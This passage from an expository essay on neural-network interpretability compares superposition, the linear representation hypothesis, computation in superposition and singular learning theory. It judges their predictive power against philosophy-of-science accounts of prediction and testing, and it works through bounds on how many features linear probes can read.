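# Superposition, Linear Representation, Computation in Superposition and Singular Learning Theory as Foundations for Interpretability

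## What are the four theories, and what would an anchor do?

Interpretability is the area of machine learning that tries to work out what happens inside a trained neural network. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic that takes in numbers, such as the pixels of a photograph or codes for the words of a sentence. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sums on, usually after a simple nonlinear step. The most common such step in this literature is the ReLU, which replaces every negative sum with zero. Training changes the weights a little at a time to reduce the loss, a score for how wrong the outputs are. Nobody writes the resulting procedure by hand, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) observes that in almost all cases the network's developers do not understand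 it.

Researchers have many findings about these inner workings but no agreed theory that would have let them predict those findings. The four main candidates are the linear representation hypothesis, superposition, computation in superposition, and singular learning theory. Understanding them requires knowing a few terms.

### The basic concepts

When a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called its activations. A layer of three neurons might produce (0.2, 0, 1.7) for one sentence and (0, 0.9, 0.4) for another. Each list is a point in a space with one dimension per number, so these are two points in three-dimensional space. Layers in large language models produce thousands of numbers, so their activations are points in a space with thousands of dimensions.

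A feature is a property of the input whose value the network represents. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give the examples "is written in French" and "mentions a dog" in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Researchers disagree on a more exact definition. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, an essay on reverse-engineering image classifiers, define a feature as any function that turns the input into a single number. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, lean towards defining it as a property that would get its own neuron in a large enough network. They also warn against settling on a definition too early.

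A direction is a fixed mix of neurons, say two parts of the first neuron to one part of the third. The standard example comes from word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that stand for words. Take the list for "king", subtract the one for "man", add the one for "woman", and the result is roughly the list for "queen", as though one direction carried gender and another royalty. If features are directions, a layer's activations $h$ are a sum

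$$h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots + f_d w_d,$$

where $w_i$ is the direction for feature $i$ and $f_i$ is how strongly that feature is present.

Sparsity means that most of the $f_i$ are zero on any given input. Elhage and colleagues use themselves as an example. Language models contain information about some of them, people with a modest public presence who are presumably mentioned less than once in a million tokens (words or pieces of words).

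Networks would be easier to interpret if each neuron stood for one feature, but only some neurons come close. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, Olah and colleagues found neurons that respond to curves at a particular angle and to little else. They also describe a neuron in the same network that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and they could find no subtle shared property that would explain the combination. Neurons like this, called polysemantic, also make the weights hard to read. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the one weight between them covers 25 possible connections.

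Three methods for finding features come up often. One is the probe, a simple classifier or regression that researchers train to predict a named property from activations. To build a probe for French, they would record the network's activations on thousands of sentences, label each sentence as French or not, and fit a weighted sum that separates the two groups. Probes detect correlation, so a successful probe does not show that the network uses the information.

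Steering tests more directly whether a model uses a direction. Researchers add the direction to the activations while the model is running, without changing the weights, and observe how the output changes. If adding a direction for positive sentiment makes the model's film reviews warmer, then the direction affects the output. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) lists truthfulness, sentiment and refusal among the concepts that earlier researchers have both probed and steered.

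Unlike probing and steering, a sparse autoencoder doesn't require researchers to choose a property in advance. It is a second network, which researchers train to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. For a French sentence about a dog, it might return 2.1 times direction 4,017 plus 0.8 times direction 12,350. People or another model then look at which inputs activate those directions and label them "French" and "dog". It is a separate question whether the dictionary holds the first network's own features or just a convenient set of directions for rebuilding its activations.

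Nobody can check the answer in a real network, because nobody has a list of its true features. Researchers therefore use toy models, which are small networks trained on artificial data whose features the researchers chose themselves. In one toy model, Elhage and colleagues passed inputs with five features through a layer with only two dimensions to see what the network did with the three extra features.

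### Exploring and testing

Much of interpretability's output so far is a catalogue. Olah and colleagues, for instance, found neurons in InceptionV1 that fire when one side of an image patch has fine detail and the other side is smooth. They had not expected such neurons, and only after finding them did they explain that a sharp object in front of a blurred background has this kind of boundary.

The historian of science Friedrich Steinle calls this way of working exploratory experimentation (*Entering New Fields*, 1997). He says it is typical of periods when no theory, or even no conceptual framework, is available. The experimenter varies many conditions, looks for rules that stay stable, and searches for a way of representing things in which those rules can be stated. One of Steinle's cases is Ampère's early work on electromagnetism.

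In theory-driven work, experimenters start with a theory and use it to decide what to measure and what value to expect. For a neural network, they might use a layer's width and the sparsity of the features to calculate how many features the layer should hold, then count them. If they found only a tenth of the predicted number, the theory might be wrong, or the count might rest on a false assumption, such as that a sparse autoencoder finds the true features.

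The line between the two is not sharp. In *The epistemological significance of exploratory experimentation*, Beauchemin and Staley look at the Large Hadron Collider, where some searches for new physics target a specific hypothesis and others are deliberately independent of any one model. They argue that an inquiry's aims and context make it exploratory, and that exploration is not a separate kind of experiment with its own procedures. Philosophers who write on the subject also broadly agree that exploration is not free of theory.

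That last point applies to interpretability. Someone who runs a sparse autoencoder on a language model and lists whatever comes out is exploring, but has already assumed that features are directions and that they add up. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) names the linear representation hypothesis as the motivation for both linear probes and sparse autoencoders. So the field's tools rely on at least one of the four candidates, whether or not the person using them has it in mind. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) similarly argues, more generally, that interpretability researchers have mostly described the mechanisms that networks learn, with less on why those mechanisms form, and that many of their core assumptions remain implicit. Theorists could at least write those assumptions down and challenge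 them where necessary.

### What an anchor would do

An anchor for interpretability would be a theory that most of its researchers reason from. Olah and colleagues thought in 2020 that the field lacked a paradigm, though this is disputed. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a paper on what makes an explanation good in this field, quotes Henri Poincaré's remark that facts alone no more make a science than a heap of stones makes a house. The remark fairly describes the worry that interpretability has findings but no theory to organize them, though it leaves open what such a theory would be for.

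One job of an anchor is to define the basic units. Sharkey and colleagues ask how to carve a network "at its joints". Neurons and attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between words, are the obvious candidates, but they do not work well because they are often polysemantic. Olah and colleagues take cell theory as their model. In 1839 Theodor Schwann claimed that the cell is the unit of structure in living things, and biologists have used that unit ever since. He was badly wrong in also claiming that cells form much as crystals do, so an anchor can evidently be useful without being right about everything.

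An anchor would also help researchers choose experiments. In the talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland (2025) describes a steam-boiler explosion that killed ten people in Norwich in 1817. A parliamentary committee investigated and recommended safety valves, pressure tests, and wrought iron instead of cast iron. People knew from experience that higher temperatures and pressures made better engines, but they could not explain why. Thermodynamics came some decades later and introduced quantities that nobody had known to measure, such as entropy and free energy. Hoogland uses the story to argue for theory, and it supports that argument, although the committee could recommend safety valves without thermodynamics.

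Researchers also need an expected value to judge whether a result is surprising. Without one, almost any result can pass for a discovery. Suppose a probe picks out French sentences from a layer's activations with 90% accuracy. Whether that is a finding depends on what one should have expected, and in particular on the null baseline, which is how well the same probe does on a network with random weights. If it gets 88% there, there is not much to report. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) similarly argues that causal claims about a network's insides need a stable unit, predictable effects when someone intervenes on it, and clear criteria for success or failure.

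Finally, a good theory would give the limits of a method before anyone relies on it. Shi and colleagues give an example in which two features, each either 0 or 1, are stored in a single number, $h = f_1 - f_2$. If $h$ is 1, only the first feature is on, and if $h$ is −1, only the second is. If $h$ is 0, the features are either both on or both off, and the two cases can't be distinguished. Suppose each feature is on for 1% of inputs, independently of the other. Both are then on for only one in ten thousand inputs, so a decoder that treats positive and negative values separately recovers about 99% of the variance of each feature. A linear probe, which has to use a single weighted sum, never recovers more than half, even if the features are made rarer. The definition of how the features are stored is therefore enough to show, without an experiment, that a poor probe score doesn't prove a feature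 is missing.

### Four candidates

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that a network stores a feature as a direction in activation space, with the feature's strength given by the length along that direction. The main alternative is a format that no straight line captures, such as a curved surface or a code that takes several further layers to decode. *Manifold Steering* traces the hypothesis to Paul Smolensky's work of 1986, and *From Weights to Activations* (2026) points to the word-embedding results that Mikolov and colleagues published in 2013. Elhage and colleagues discussed it under its present name in 2022, and Park and colleagues stated it formally in 2024. It is often accompanied by a stronger claim, linear accessibility, that a single weighted sum of activations is enough to read each feature back. The two-features-in-one-number code above satisfies the hypothesis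 but not linear accessibility.

A layer with 100 dimensions has room for only 100 directions at right angles to each other. It has room for many more if the directions may overlap a little, but overlap causes interference, which means that reading one feature also picks up a trace of the others active at the same time. Superposition is the use of such overlaps to store more recoverable features than a layer has dimensions. The benefit outweighs the interference when features are sparse, because sparse features are seldom active together. Elhage and colleagues credit the earliest version of the idea they know of to Arora and colleagues, who suggested that the embedding of a word with several senses is a sum of one vector per sense. Olah and colleagues used the term in 2020 for something they saw in InceptionV1, where one layer has a clean car detector and the next layer spreads the car feature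 over a number of neurons that mostly detect dogs. In 2022, "Toy Models of Superposition" deliberately produced the effect in small models where the experimenters knew every feature.

If a network could store features in compressed form but not compute with them in that form, it would have to unpack them before each step, and it might not have room. The question is then whether a layer can compute more new features than it has neurons when the inputs and outputs all share the space. Elhage and colleagues tested a simple case, the absolute value. The plain method uses two ReLU neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative, so 100 features would take 200 neurons. They trained networks with 40 neurons instead, and when the features were sparse enough, the networks computed useful approximations for more features than they had neurons.

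The mathematics of computation in superposition came later. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) credits Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni with posing the problem in algorithmic form, for networks that take many yes-or-no features and compute which combinations are true together. It relates the amount of superposition and the number of parameters to the features a network computes. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) gives explicit constructions that let a narrow network compute what a wider logical circuit does.

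The other three theories describe the format of a trained network's features, their number and the calculations on them, all for a fixed set of weights. Singular learning theory is about how training arrives at those weights, out of all the settings that fit the data. Sumio Watanabe developed it in statistics from the late 1990s onwards, before it was used in interpretability. It starts from degeneracy, the fact that many different settings of the weights can give exactly the same function. For example, doubling all the weights going into a ReLU neuron and halving all those coming out leaves every output the same. The lowest points of the loss therefore form flat regions rather than isolated points.

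Hoogland explains the consequence with two valleys, one slightly deeper but narrow and the other slightly shallower but very wide. An idealised Bayesian learner, which spreads its belief over all possible weights and updates on the data, at first puts most of its belief in the wide valley because it is much larger. As data accumulate, the small difference in depth counts for more, and at some point the belief jumps to the narrow valley. Free energy measures the trade-off between fit and complexity in this calculation. The local learning coefficient measures how degenerate the loss is around a given solution, and lower values mean effectively simpler solutions. Real networks are instead trained by stochastic gradient descent, which takes small downhill steps on batches of data. Hoogland acknowledges this difference and explains that researchers derive predictions for the idealised learner,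 then check whether they hold for networks trained the ordinary way.

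## How can a theory that predicts be told from a vocabulary that describes?

All four candidates supply terms, such as superposition and degeneracy, that researchers can apply to a result after seeing it. Working out the result beforehand is harder. Philosophers of science call the first accommodation and the second prediction. In the older usage, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), a prediction is a theory's consequence that nobody had verified when the theory was constructed, and an accommodation is a consequence that somebody had already verified.

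Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a theory deserves more credit for predicting a result than for explaining one already known. In the nineteenth century, William Whewell thought that a theory could not correctly predict a surprising result by chance. John Stuart Mill answered that such successes impress "the ignorant vulgar" and that he found it strange for scientific thinkers to make much of them.

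### Risk, novelty and severity

Popper (1957), in the lecture *Science*, traces his view to Vienna in 1919, when he described a case to Alfred Adler, a psychologist who explained behaviour by feelings of inferiority. The case did not seem to fit Adler's theory, but Adler explained it at once, without having seen the child concerned, and cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that Adler would presumably now add this case to that experience. He objected that Adler could have explained any case. Adler's theory could explain why one man drowns a child, because he needs to prove that he dares to commit a crime, and why another risks his life to save one, because he needs to prove that he dares to attempt the rescue. If the theory fits both men equally well, neither man's behaviour is evidence for it.

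Popper used Einstein's theory of gravity as the contrasting case. Physicists could calculate from it how far the sun would bend the light of a star behind it. Astronomers measured the shift during the eclipse of 1919, and if they had clearly found none, the theory would have been wrong. Popper concluded that a confirmation should count only if it comes from a risky prediction, meaning one that people would not have expected to succeed without the theory.

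Lakatos (1973), in *Science and Pseudoscience*, objected that scientists do not behave like this. When a planet strays from its calculated path, astronomers keep Newton's laws and change another assumption, such as how the atmosphere bends light. He called the laws the "hard core" of a research programme and the adjustable assumptions its "protective belt". He accepted changes to the belt as long as the programme kept leading to novel facts. Halley, for example, observed a short stretch of a comet's path and used Newton's theory to calculate that the comet would return decades later, which it did. Lakatos called a programme degenerating if its theorists only explained facts they already knew. His example was Marxism, whose followers had expected the first socialist revolution in the most industrial country and explained afterwards why it took place in Russia.

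Whether evidence was discovered after a theory is a poor measure of how well it supports the theory, though. Astronomers knew about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein proposed general relativity, and physicists still count it as strong evidence for the theory. The philosopher John Worrall therefore proposed use-novelty, the criterion that evidence supports a theory if the theorist did not use it to build the theory. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, he denies that the order of theory and evidence matters in itself.

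In one of Worrall's examples, light from a sodium lamp passes through two slits and produces a pattern of bright and dark fringes. The wave theory doesn't specify the wavelength of sodium light, so physicists calculate it from the fringes. Those fringes then fit the theory automatically, so they don't support the idea that light is a wave. But once the wavelength is known, the theory also predicts the pattern for a single slit, and comparing that prediction with the observed pattern does test the theory.

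Mayo (1996), in *Severe Tests and Novel Evidence*, thinks that use-novelty is still only a stand-in for severity. A test is severe if the hypothesis would probably have failed it had the hypothesis been false. Suppose a teacher averages a class's exam scores and reports 61. The teacher derived this claim from the scores, yet the scores support it as well as any data could, because a false average would not have matched them.

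Searching through many candidates can turn up convincing matches by chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study that compared many aspects of infant care, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail-biting. With so many pairs, some would correlate strongly even if infant care and later traits were unrelated. Searching a sparse autoencoder's dictionary has the same problem. If the dictionary has 10,000 directions, and each irrelevant one has a one in 1,000 chance of looking like a "French" direction, about ten will look like one by chance.

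A prediction recorded in advance gives readers of a machine-learning paper some protection against overfitting, where a theorist who has all the data matches its noise as well as its pattern. Some philosophers think that prediction has no special value. John Maynard Keynes argued that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have other grounds for it, and that its support comes from those grounds. Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober do worry about overfitting, but they add that it no longer matters who predicted what if one can inspect two theories and compare their fit and their number of adjustable parameters. This seems right in principle, but readers can seldom see how many measures and settings the researchers tried, so they cannot check for overfitting directly.

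### Five questions

The later sections put these questions to each theory's results and refer to them by number.

1. Did the theorists fix the value before they saw the data, with no parameter fitted to them?
2. Is the prediction a number, an exponent or a boundary, or only a direction of change?
3. Can researchers measure every input, above all the features, independently of the outcome?
4. Do rival accounts or a null baseline give a different value?
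5. Does the prediction hold outside the toy model that suggested it?

Question 1 allows partial success. Theorists might fit one constant on small networks and then calculate what large networks will do, much as physicists can fit a wavelength to a two-slit pattern and then use it to predict the single-slit pattern. A calculation that matches an old measurement can also count if nobody tuned it to match. This is hard to establish, because a theorist who knows the answer may steer towards it without noticing.

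Question 2 is about how easily a false theory could pass. A theory that implies only that interference falls as layers get wider has a fair chance of being right by luck, because interference can only fall, rise or stay the same. Luck is much less likely to explain a correct prediction that interference halves each time the width doubles. Mayo makes a similar point about Augustin Fresnel's wave theory of light. Fresnel compared it with 125 measurements of the fringes beside a straight edge's shadow, and 115 of them agreed to within a hundredth of a millimetre. Scientists already knew about the fringes, but she argues that the agreement impressed the committee judging his work because it would have been very improbable if the theory were badly wrong.

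Question 3 is difficult for interpretability because nobody can directly observe a network's features. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) compares features to subatomic particles, which physicists also had to posit before they could find them. Positing features is fine, but a formula that gives a network's loss from its number of features cannot fail if researchers keep adjusting the assumed number until the formula matches the loss they measured.

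The eclipse of 1919 illustrates question 4. Einstein's theory predicted that starlight passing the edge of the sun would shift by 1.75 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Popper notes in a footnote that classical physics gives about half of this effect if light is treated as a stream of projectiles. The astronomers therefore had to tell 1.75 apart from about 0.87 as well as from zero. Photographs that excluded only zero would not have distinguished Einstein's theory from this version of Newton's. In interpretability, the value to beat is often the one from a network with random weights.

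Question 5 follows from use-novelty. If a theorist used a toy model's behaviour to develop a theory, the theory's agreement with that model is weak evidence for it. Toy models are also simpler than language. Their designers often make every feature equally common and independent of the rest, whereas in language, features such as "is written in French" and "mentions Paris" tend to occur together.

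### Two claims about superposition

Someone might explain why the neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars does so by saying, "this neuron is polysemantic because of superposition". If the only sign of superposition is that the neuron responds to unrelated things, this claim redescribes the effect without explaining it. Hochstein's *Mechanistic Mayhem* recalls a standard example of the same failure: opium makes people fall asleep because, as a general rule, opium makes people fall asleep.

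It is not completely empty, however, because neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, "French" and "dog", whose directions are (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both neurons react to both features, but the two directions are at right angles, so the layer is not storing more features than it has dimensions. Someone could therefore find the claim about superposition false by counting the layer's features independently, but not by looking only at the neuron.

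The claim does badly on the five questions. Researchers make it after seeing the neuron, and it gives no numerical value. It depends on the number of features, which they don't know, and a layer without superposition could contain the same neuron. Question 5 barely applies, because the claim gives researchers nothing to check in another network.

For a claim of the form "below this activation probability the network will store both features", the storage scheme from the previous section, $h = f_1 - f_2$, is simple enough that we can work out such a probability by hand. Let $f_1$ be "French" and $f_2$ be "dog". Each is independently 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. The layer has room for one number, $h$. We assume the network has only two options.

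It can keep "French" and ignore "dog" by setting $h = f_1$ and always outputting 0 for "dog". Its squared error is then 1 whenever a dog appears, so its average error is $p$.

Or it can store both, with $h = f_1 - f_2$, and read zero as neither. It goes wrong only when both features are present, because it misses both. The squared error is then 2, and this happens with probability $p^2$, so the average error is $2p^2$. Storing both is better when

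$$2p^2 < p, \quad \text{that is, when } p < \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

At $p = 0.1$ the average errors are 0.02 for storing both and 0.1 for keeping one. At $p = 0.8$ they are 1.28 and 0.8, so the network should keep one.

Nobody had to train a network to get the value of one half. Researchers could now train networks at values of $p$ on either side of one half and see which scheme each one learns. They would know the features, because they generated the data. Two rival ideas predict different results. If networks never store more features than they have dimensions, they should keep one feature at every $p$. If they always store everything they can, they should store both at every $p$. The claim therefore does well on questions 1 to 4 and leaves only question 5 open. Elhage and colleagues drew a boundary of this general kind for their toy models.

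### Four products of theory

Theorists produce several kinds of result, and a reader needs to know which kind a result is before asking whether an experiment agrees with it. The first three examples in this table are invented.

| Product | Example | What would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Existence proof | Some setting of the weights lets 40 neurons compute 100 functions | An error in the proof, or wrong outputs when someone builds and runs that network |
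| Bound | No layer of 100 neurons can store more than 5,000 features with an error below 1% | A single network that meets the conditions and beats the limit |
| Scaling form | Interference halves whenever the width doubles | Measurements over a wide range of widths that follow a different curve |
| Point prediction | The sun shifts starlight by 1.75 arcseconds | A measurement whose margin of error excludes 1.75 |

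An existence proof shows that suitable weights exist, but training may never find them. The proof would still be valid if a thousand trained networks all failed to compute the 100 functions. To predict what trained networks compute, a theorist would have to add a claim about what training does.

A bound rules out some observations, as Popper required of a theory, but it may rule out very few. If real layers of 100 neurons hold about 300 features, no measurement will come near a limit of 5,000. Tighter bounds are more useful, such as Shi and colleagues' result that a linear probe recovers at most half the variance of each feature from $f_1 - f_2$. Because this result is mathematical, a probe that recovered 70% would not refute it, but would show that the network doesn't meet one of its conditions, such as the independence of the two features.

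Scaling forms usually include a constant that is fitted to the data, so the main prediction to test is the exponent. This requires measurements over a wide range. If interference is proportional to $1/\text{width}$, doubling the width reduces it to 50% of its original value, compared with about 54% if the exponent is 0.9 instead of 1. Noise could easily hide that difference. Increasing the width a hundredfold reduces interference to 1.0% with an exponent of 1 and about 1.6% with 0.9, which are much easier to tell apart.

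Point predictions are the easiest to contradict and, for a theory of neural networks, probably the hardest to make. They require a value for every quantity the theory takes as input, including the number of features and how often each one occurs.

### Which assumption is to blame?

If the prediction based on the boundary at one half fails, the fault could lie in the calculation's assumption that only two schemes are available, rather than in the idea that networks trade off interference against the benefit of storing more features. Suppose researchers train a network at $p = 0.7$ and find that it stores both features, although the calculation favours keeping one. The network could be using at least one other scheme, which stores the sum, $h = f_1 + f_2$, and outputs half of $h$ for each feature. This scheme makes an error only when exactly one feature is present, and its average error is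 $p(1-p)$. At $p = 0.7$ that is 0.21, compared with 0.7 from keeping one.

*Five Duhemian Theses* (1975) quotes the physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem as saying that a physicist can only ever test a whole group of hypotheses together. If the prediction fails, at least one hypothesis in the group is wrong, but the experiment does not show which. The hypotheses other than the one the physicist means to test are auxiliary assumptions, and they make up Lakatos's protective belt.

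In large networks, the most important auxiliary assumption is often that a sparse autoencoder finds the true features. Researchers who find only a tenth of the features that a theory predicts may give up the theory, or they may decide that the dictionary was too small, that its training went badly, that the labellers missed things, or that many features are not directions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that using sparse autoencoders means assuming that features are linearly accessible. A feature in another format could be present in the layer but missing from the dictionary.

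A favourable result has the same problem. Suppose the researchers find 6,000 active directions in a layer of 1,000 neurons. That looks like superposition, but they chose the size of the dictionary. If they gave it 16,000 directions, they may well have found more than 1,000 active ones whatever the layer contained. *Case Study*, an online assessment of the evidence for superposition, therefore treats the success of sparse autoencoders as consistent with the theory but not as confirmation of it. Its alternative explanations include an oversized dictionary and a network that spreads information redundantly over many neurons.

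Duhem argued that no experiment can conclusively refute an isolated hypothesis. Joy (1979), in *Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses*, argues that this does not mean someone can always rescue the hypothesis by changing other assumptions.

It also matters how people rescue a claim after a failed prediction. Mayo imagines a psychic who claims to see drawings inside sealed envelopes, fails a test, and then says the gift does not work while sceptical scientists are watching. The physicists of 1919 had a better excuse when they discarded one set of eclipse results that disagreed with Einstein's value, on the grounds that the sun's heat had damaged a mirror in the apparatus. Mayo considers this legitimate because the evidence about the mirror was good, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that another philosopher, Hudson, thinks there was reason to doubt it. Both sides were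 still arguing about the mirror, which physicists could examine separately from Einstein's theory.

By this standard, the reply about $f_1 + f_2$ is respectable, because anyone can check whether the network outputs one half for each feature when only one is present. Researchers can also test sparse autoencoders separately. They can train one on a toy model whose features they know and count how many it recovers, or train one on a network with random weights and count the "features" it produces. They can decide the dictionary size and what would count as failure before they see the results. They are closer to the psychic if they do none of this and blame the autoencoder only when the count comes out wrong.

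### What a vocabulary is good for

A vocabulary that predicts nothing yet can still be worth keeping, because it can lead researchers to measurements they could not have planned in older terms. People who think only in terms of neurons have little reason to look for directions that combine several neurons. Once researchers suspected that a layer could hold more features than neurons, it made sense to build dictionaries with more directions than neurons, and then to steer models with those directions. Lakatos makes a similar point about Einstein's theory, which gave astronomers a reason to compare the apparent distance between two stars at night with the distance during an eclipse, something nobody had thought of doing.

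Better measurement can also turn a description into a testable claim. Wolfgang Pauli proposed the neutrino in 1930 to account for energy that seemed to go missing in radioactive decay. Philosophers still cite it as a hypothesis that looked ad hoc, but physicists detected it in 1956. Similarly, the claim that neurons are polysemantic because of superposition would become testable if someone found a reliable way to count a layer's features without assuming superposition.

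Lakatos wanted people to treat young programmes leniently, because they may take decades to produce anything novel. He thought supporters could even stay with a degenerating programme and try to improve it without being dishonest, as long as they kept its record public. For interpretability, that would mean publishing failed predictions alongside successful ones.

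## What does the linear representation hypothesis say, and how many features does it allow?

Elhage and colleagues state the linear representation hypothesis as the claim that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted two new papers that used the hypothesis's name in 2022 and 447 in 2025. Researchers use the name for several different claims, and the number of features a layer can hold depends on which of them is true.

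### Some features or all features

The one-sentence version does not specify whether every feature is a direction. In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith (2024) distinguishes a weak hypothesis, that some or many features are directions, from a strong one, that all or nearly all of them are. He considers the weak hypothesis well supported and the strong one speculative, because finding many linear features is weak evidence that the rest are linear.

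A single counterexample refutes the strong hypothesis, taken literally, and researchers have reported several, including a circular layout for the days of the week. The weak hypothesis is much harder to refute because, as Lee and colleagues point out, its defenders can answer any counterexample by saying that this feature wasn't one of the "some". Lee and colleagues would replace it with claims about one named feature, in one layer of one model, on one dataset, such as "a weighted sum of layer 12's activations picks out the French sentences in this collection with at most 5% error". A researcher could check that claim and find it false. They also want researchers to specify whether they mean that someone can read the feature from the activations or that the model uses it.

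### Park, Choe and Veitch's word pairs

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis in Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch tried to connect reading a feature with changing it. They started from counterfactual pairs, which differ in a single concept, as "king" and "queen" differ in gender. A concept could be linear in three senses: all its pairs differ along one shared direction, a linear probe can measure it, or adding a vector to the activations can change it.

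The connection between these is easiest to see at a language model's last layer. There the model has turned the text so far into a vector $\lambda$, and each possible next word $y$ has a vector $\gamma(y)$. The word's score is the dot product $\lambda \cdot \gamma(y)$, which multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, and a higher score means a higher probability. "Queen" therefore beats "king" by

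$$\lambda \cdot \big(\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king})\big).$$

If "woman" and "man" differ along the same direction as every other female–male word pair, that direction is a probe for gender. Its dot product with $\lambda$ measures how strongly the model favours the female word.

Steering may need a different vector from the probe. Suppose, in two dimensions, that female words differ from male ones by (1, 0) and French words differ from English ones by (1, 1). Adding (1, 0) to $\lambda$ raises the female score by 1, but it also raises the French score by 1. Adding (1, −1) raises the female score by 1 and leaves the French score unchanged. So the probe for gender is (1, 0), while the vector that changes gender without changing language is (1, −1), 45 degrees away.

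Park and colleagues reconcile the two with a "causal inner product", a way of measuring angles in which concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and language, are at right angles. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as a change of coordinates. Multiplying the word vectors by a suitable matrix and the context vectors by the inverse of its transpose leaves the model's predictions unchanged. In the example, one such change of coordinates turns both the gender probe and the gender steering vector into (1, 0).

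This works only where word vectors are available. Lee and colleagues note that the theory covers only the last layer, although researchers tend to find the clearest linear features in the middle layers. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) adds that no pair of single words stands for a concept like truthfulness, and that one pair can differ in several concepts at once. Park and colleagues found linear concept directions in LLaMA-2 and reported that independent concepts were at right angles. But Lee and colleagues cite later work in which random concepts were also nearly at right angles, so the right angles are weak evidence.

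### Linear storage and linear reading

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, split the hypothesis differently, into separate claims about linear storage and linear reading. Elhage and colleagues had reasoned that the first implies the second, because a neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature stored as a direction.

They write $d$ for the number of neurons, $m$ for the number of features and $z$ for the list of feature values. Linear representation is the familiar claim that the activations are a sum of feature directions,

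$$f(z) = Az = z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2 + \dots + z_m a_m,$$

where the column $a_i$ of the matrix $A$ is feature $i$'s representation vector. Linear accessibility means that each feature also has a probe vector $b_i$ whose dot product with the activations is close to $z_i$. With the probe vectors as the columns of a matrix $B$, the condition is that $B^T A z$ is close to $z$. "Close" means that every feature's reading is within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of its true value. This has to hold for every input on which at most $k$ features are active, with values between −1 and 1. The reading for feature $i$ is

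$$b_i \cdot f(z) = z_i\,(b_i \cdot a_i) + \sum_{j \neq i} z_j\,(b_i \cdot a_j).$$

The first term should equal $z_i$, and the sum is interference.

Signal-processing researchers working on compressed sensing showed in 2006 how wide a layer must be if the decoder can be any procedure. Compressed sensing recovers a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, from far fewer measurements than the list has entries. Among the lists of feature values that would produce the observed activations, a standard decoder called basis pursuit picks the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum.

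Suppose two neurons store three features in the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activations are (0.6, 0.8). The third feature could be present alone at strength 1, or the first could be present at 0.6 and the second at 0.8. The absolute values of the strengths add up to 1 in the first case and 1.4 in the second, so basis pursuit selects the third feature alone. A linear probe can't make this comparison. A probe that outputs 1 for the first feature and 0 for the second has to be (1, 0), so it outputs 0.6 when only the third feature is present.

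With a suitable $A$, basis pursuit exactly recovers every list with at most $k$ active features, and it needs a width of at most a constant times $k \log(m/k)$. For linear probes, Garg and colleagues prove that a constant times $k^2 \log m$ is enough and that at least a constant times $(k^2/\log k)\log(m/k)$ is necessary. Apart from logarithmic factors, the width that linear probes need grows with the square of the number of active features. In both cases, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons if $k$ stays fixed.

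### Why linear reading takes nearly $k^2$ neurons

The proof that $k^2 \log m$ is enough uses random directions. Each feature gets a vector of length 1 whose $d$ entries are $+1/\sqrt{d}$ or $-1/\sqrt{d}$, chosen by coin flips, and the same vector serves as its probe. The overlap (dot product) of two vectors is an average of $d$ random signs, so its size is usually around $1/\sqrt{d}$. The chance that its size exceeds some limit $\mu$ is at most $2e^{-d\mu^2/2}$. There are about $m^2/2$ pairs of features, so the chance that at least one pair exceeds the limit is at most $m^2 e^{-d\mu^2/2}$. This is less than one when $d$ is greater than $4\ln m/\mu^2$, so at that width some choice of signs keeps every overlap below $\mu$.

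When $k$ features are active, their overlaps can add up to at most $k\mu$. To keep the error below $\epsilon$, each overlap must be below $\epsilon/k$. Substituting this for $\mu$ gives a width of $4k^2 \ln m/\epsilon^2$. Both $k$ and $\epsilon$ are squared because the overlaps are inversely proportional to the square root of the width, so halving them takes four times as many neurons.

The lower bound is harder to prove because the proof must rule out every choice of directions and probes. Garg and colleagues look at the $m \times m$ matrix $B^T A$, whose $(i, j)$ entry is probe $i$'s response to feature $j$. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1, and its rank (the largest number of linearly independent rows) is at most $d$ because every response passes through $d$ neurons.

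Noga Alon proved in 2003 that a matrix with ones on its diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have a high rank. If $d$ is too small, some off-diagonal entry must therefore be larger than $\epsilon/k$, so two features interfere noticeably. But one such pair doesn't break the tolerance, so the proof needs a single probe that many features disturb.

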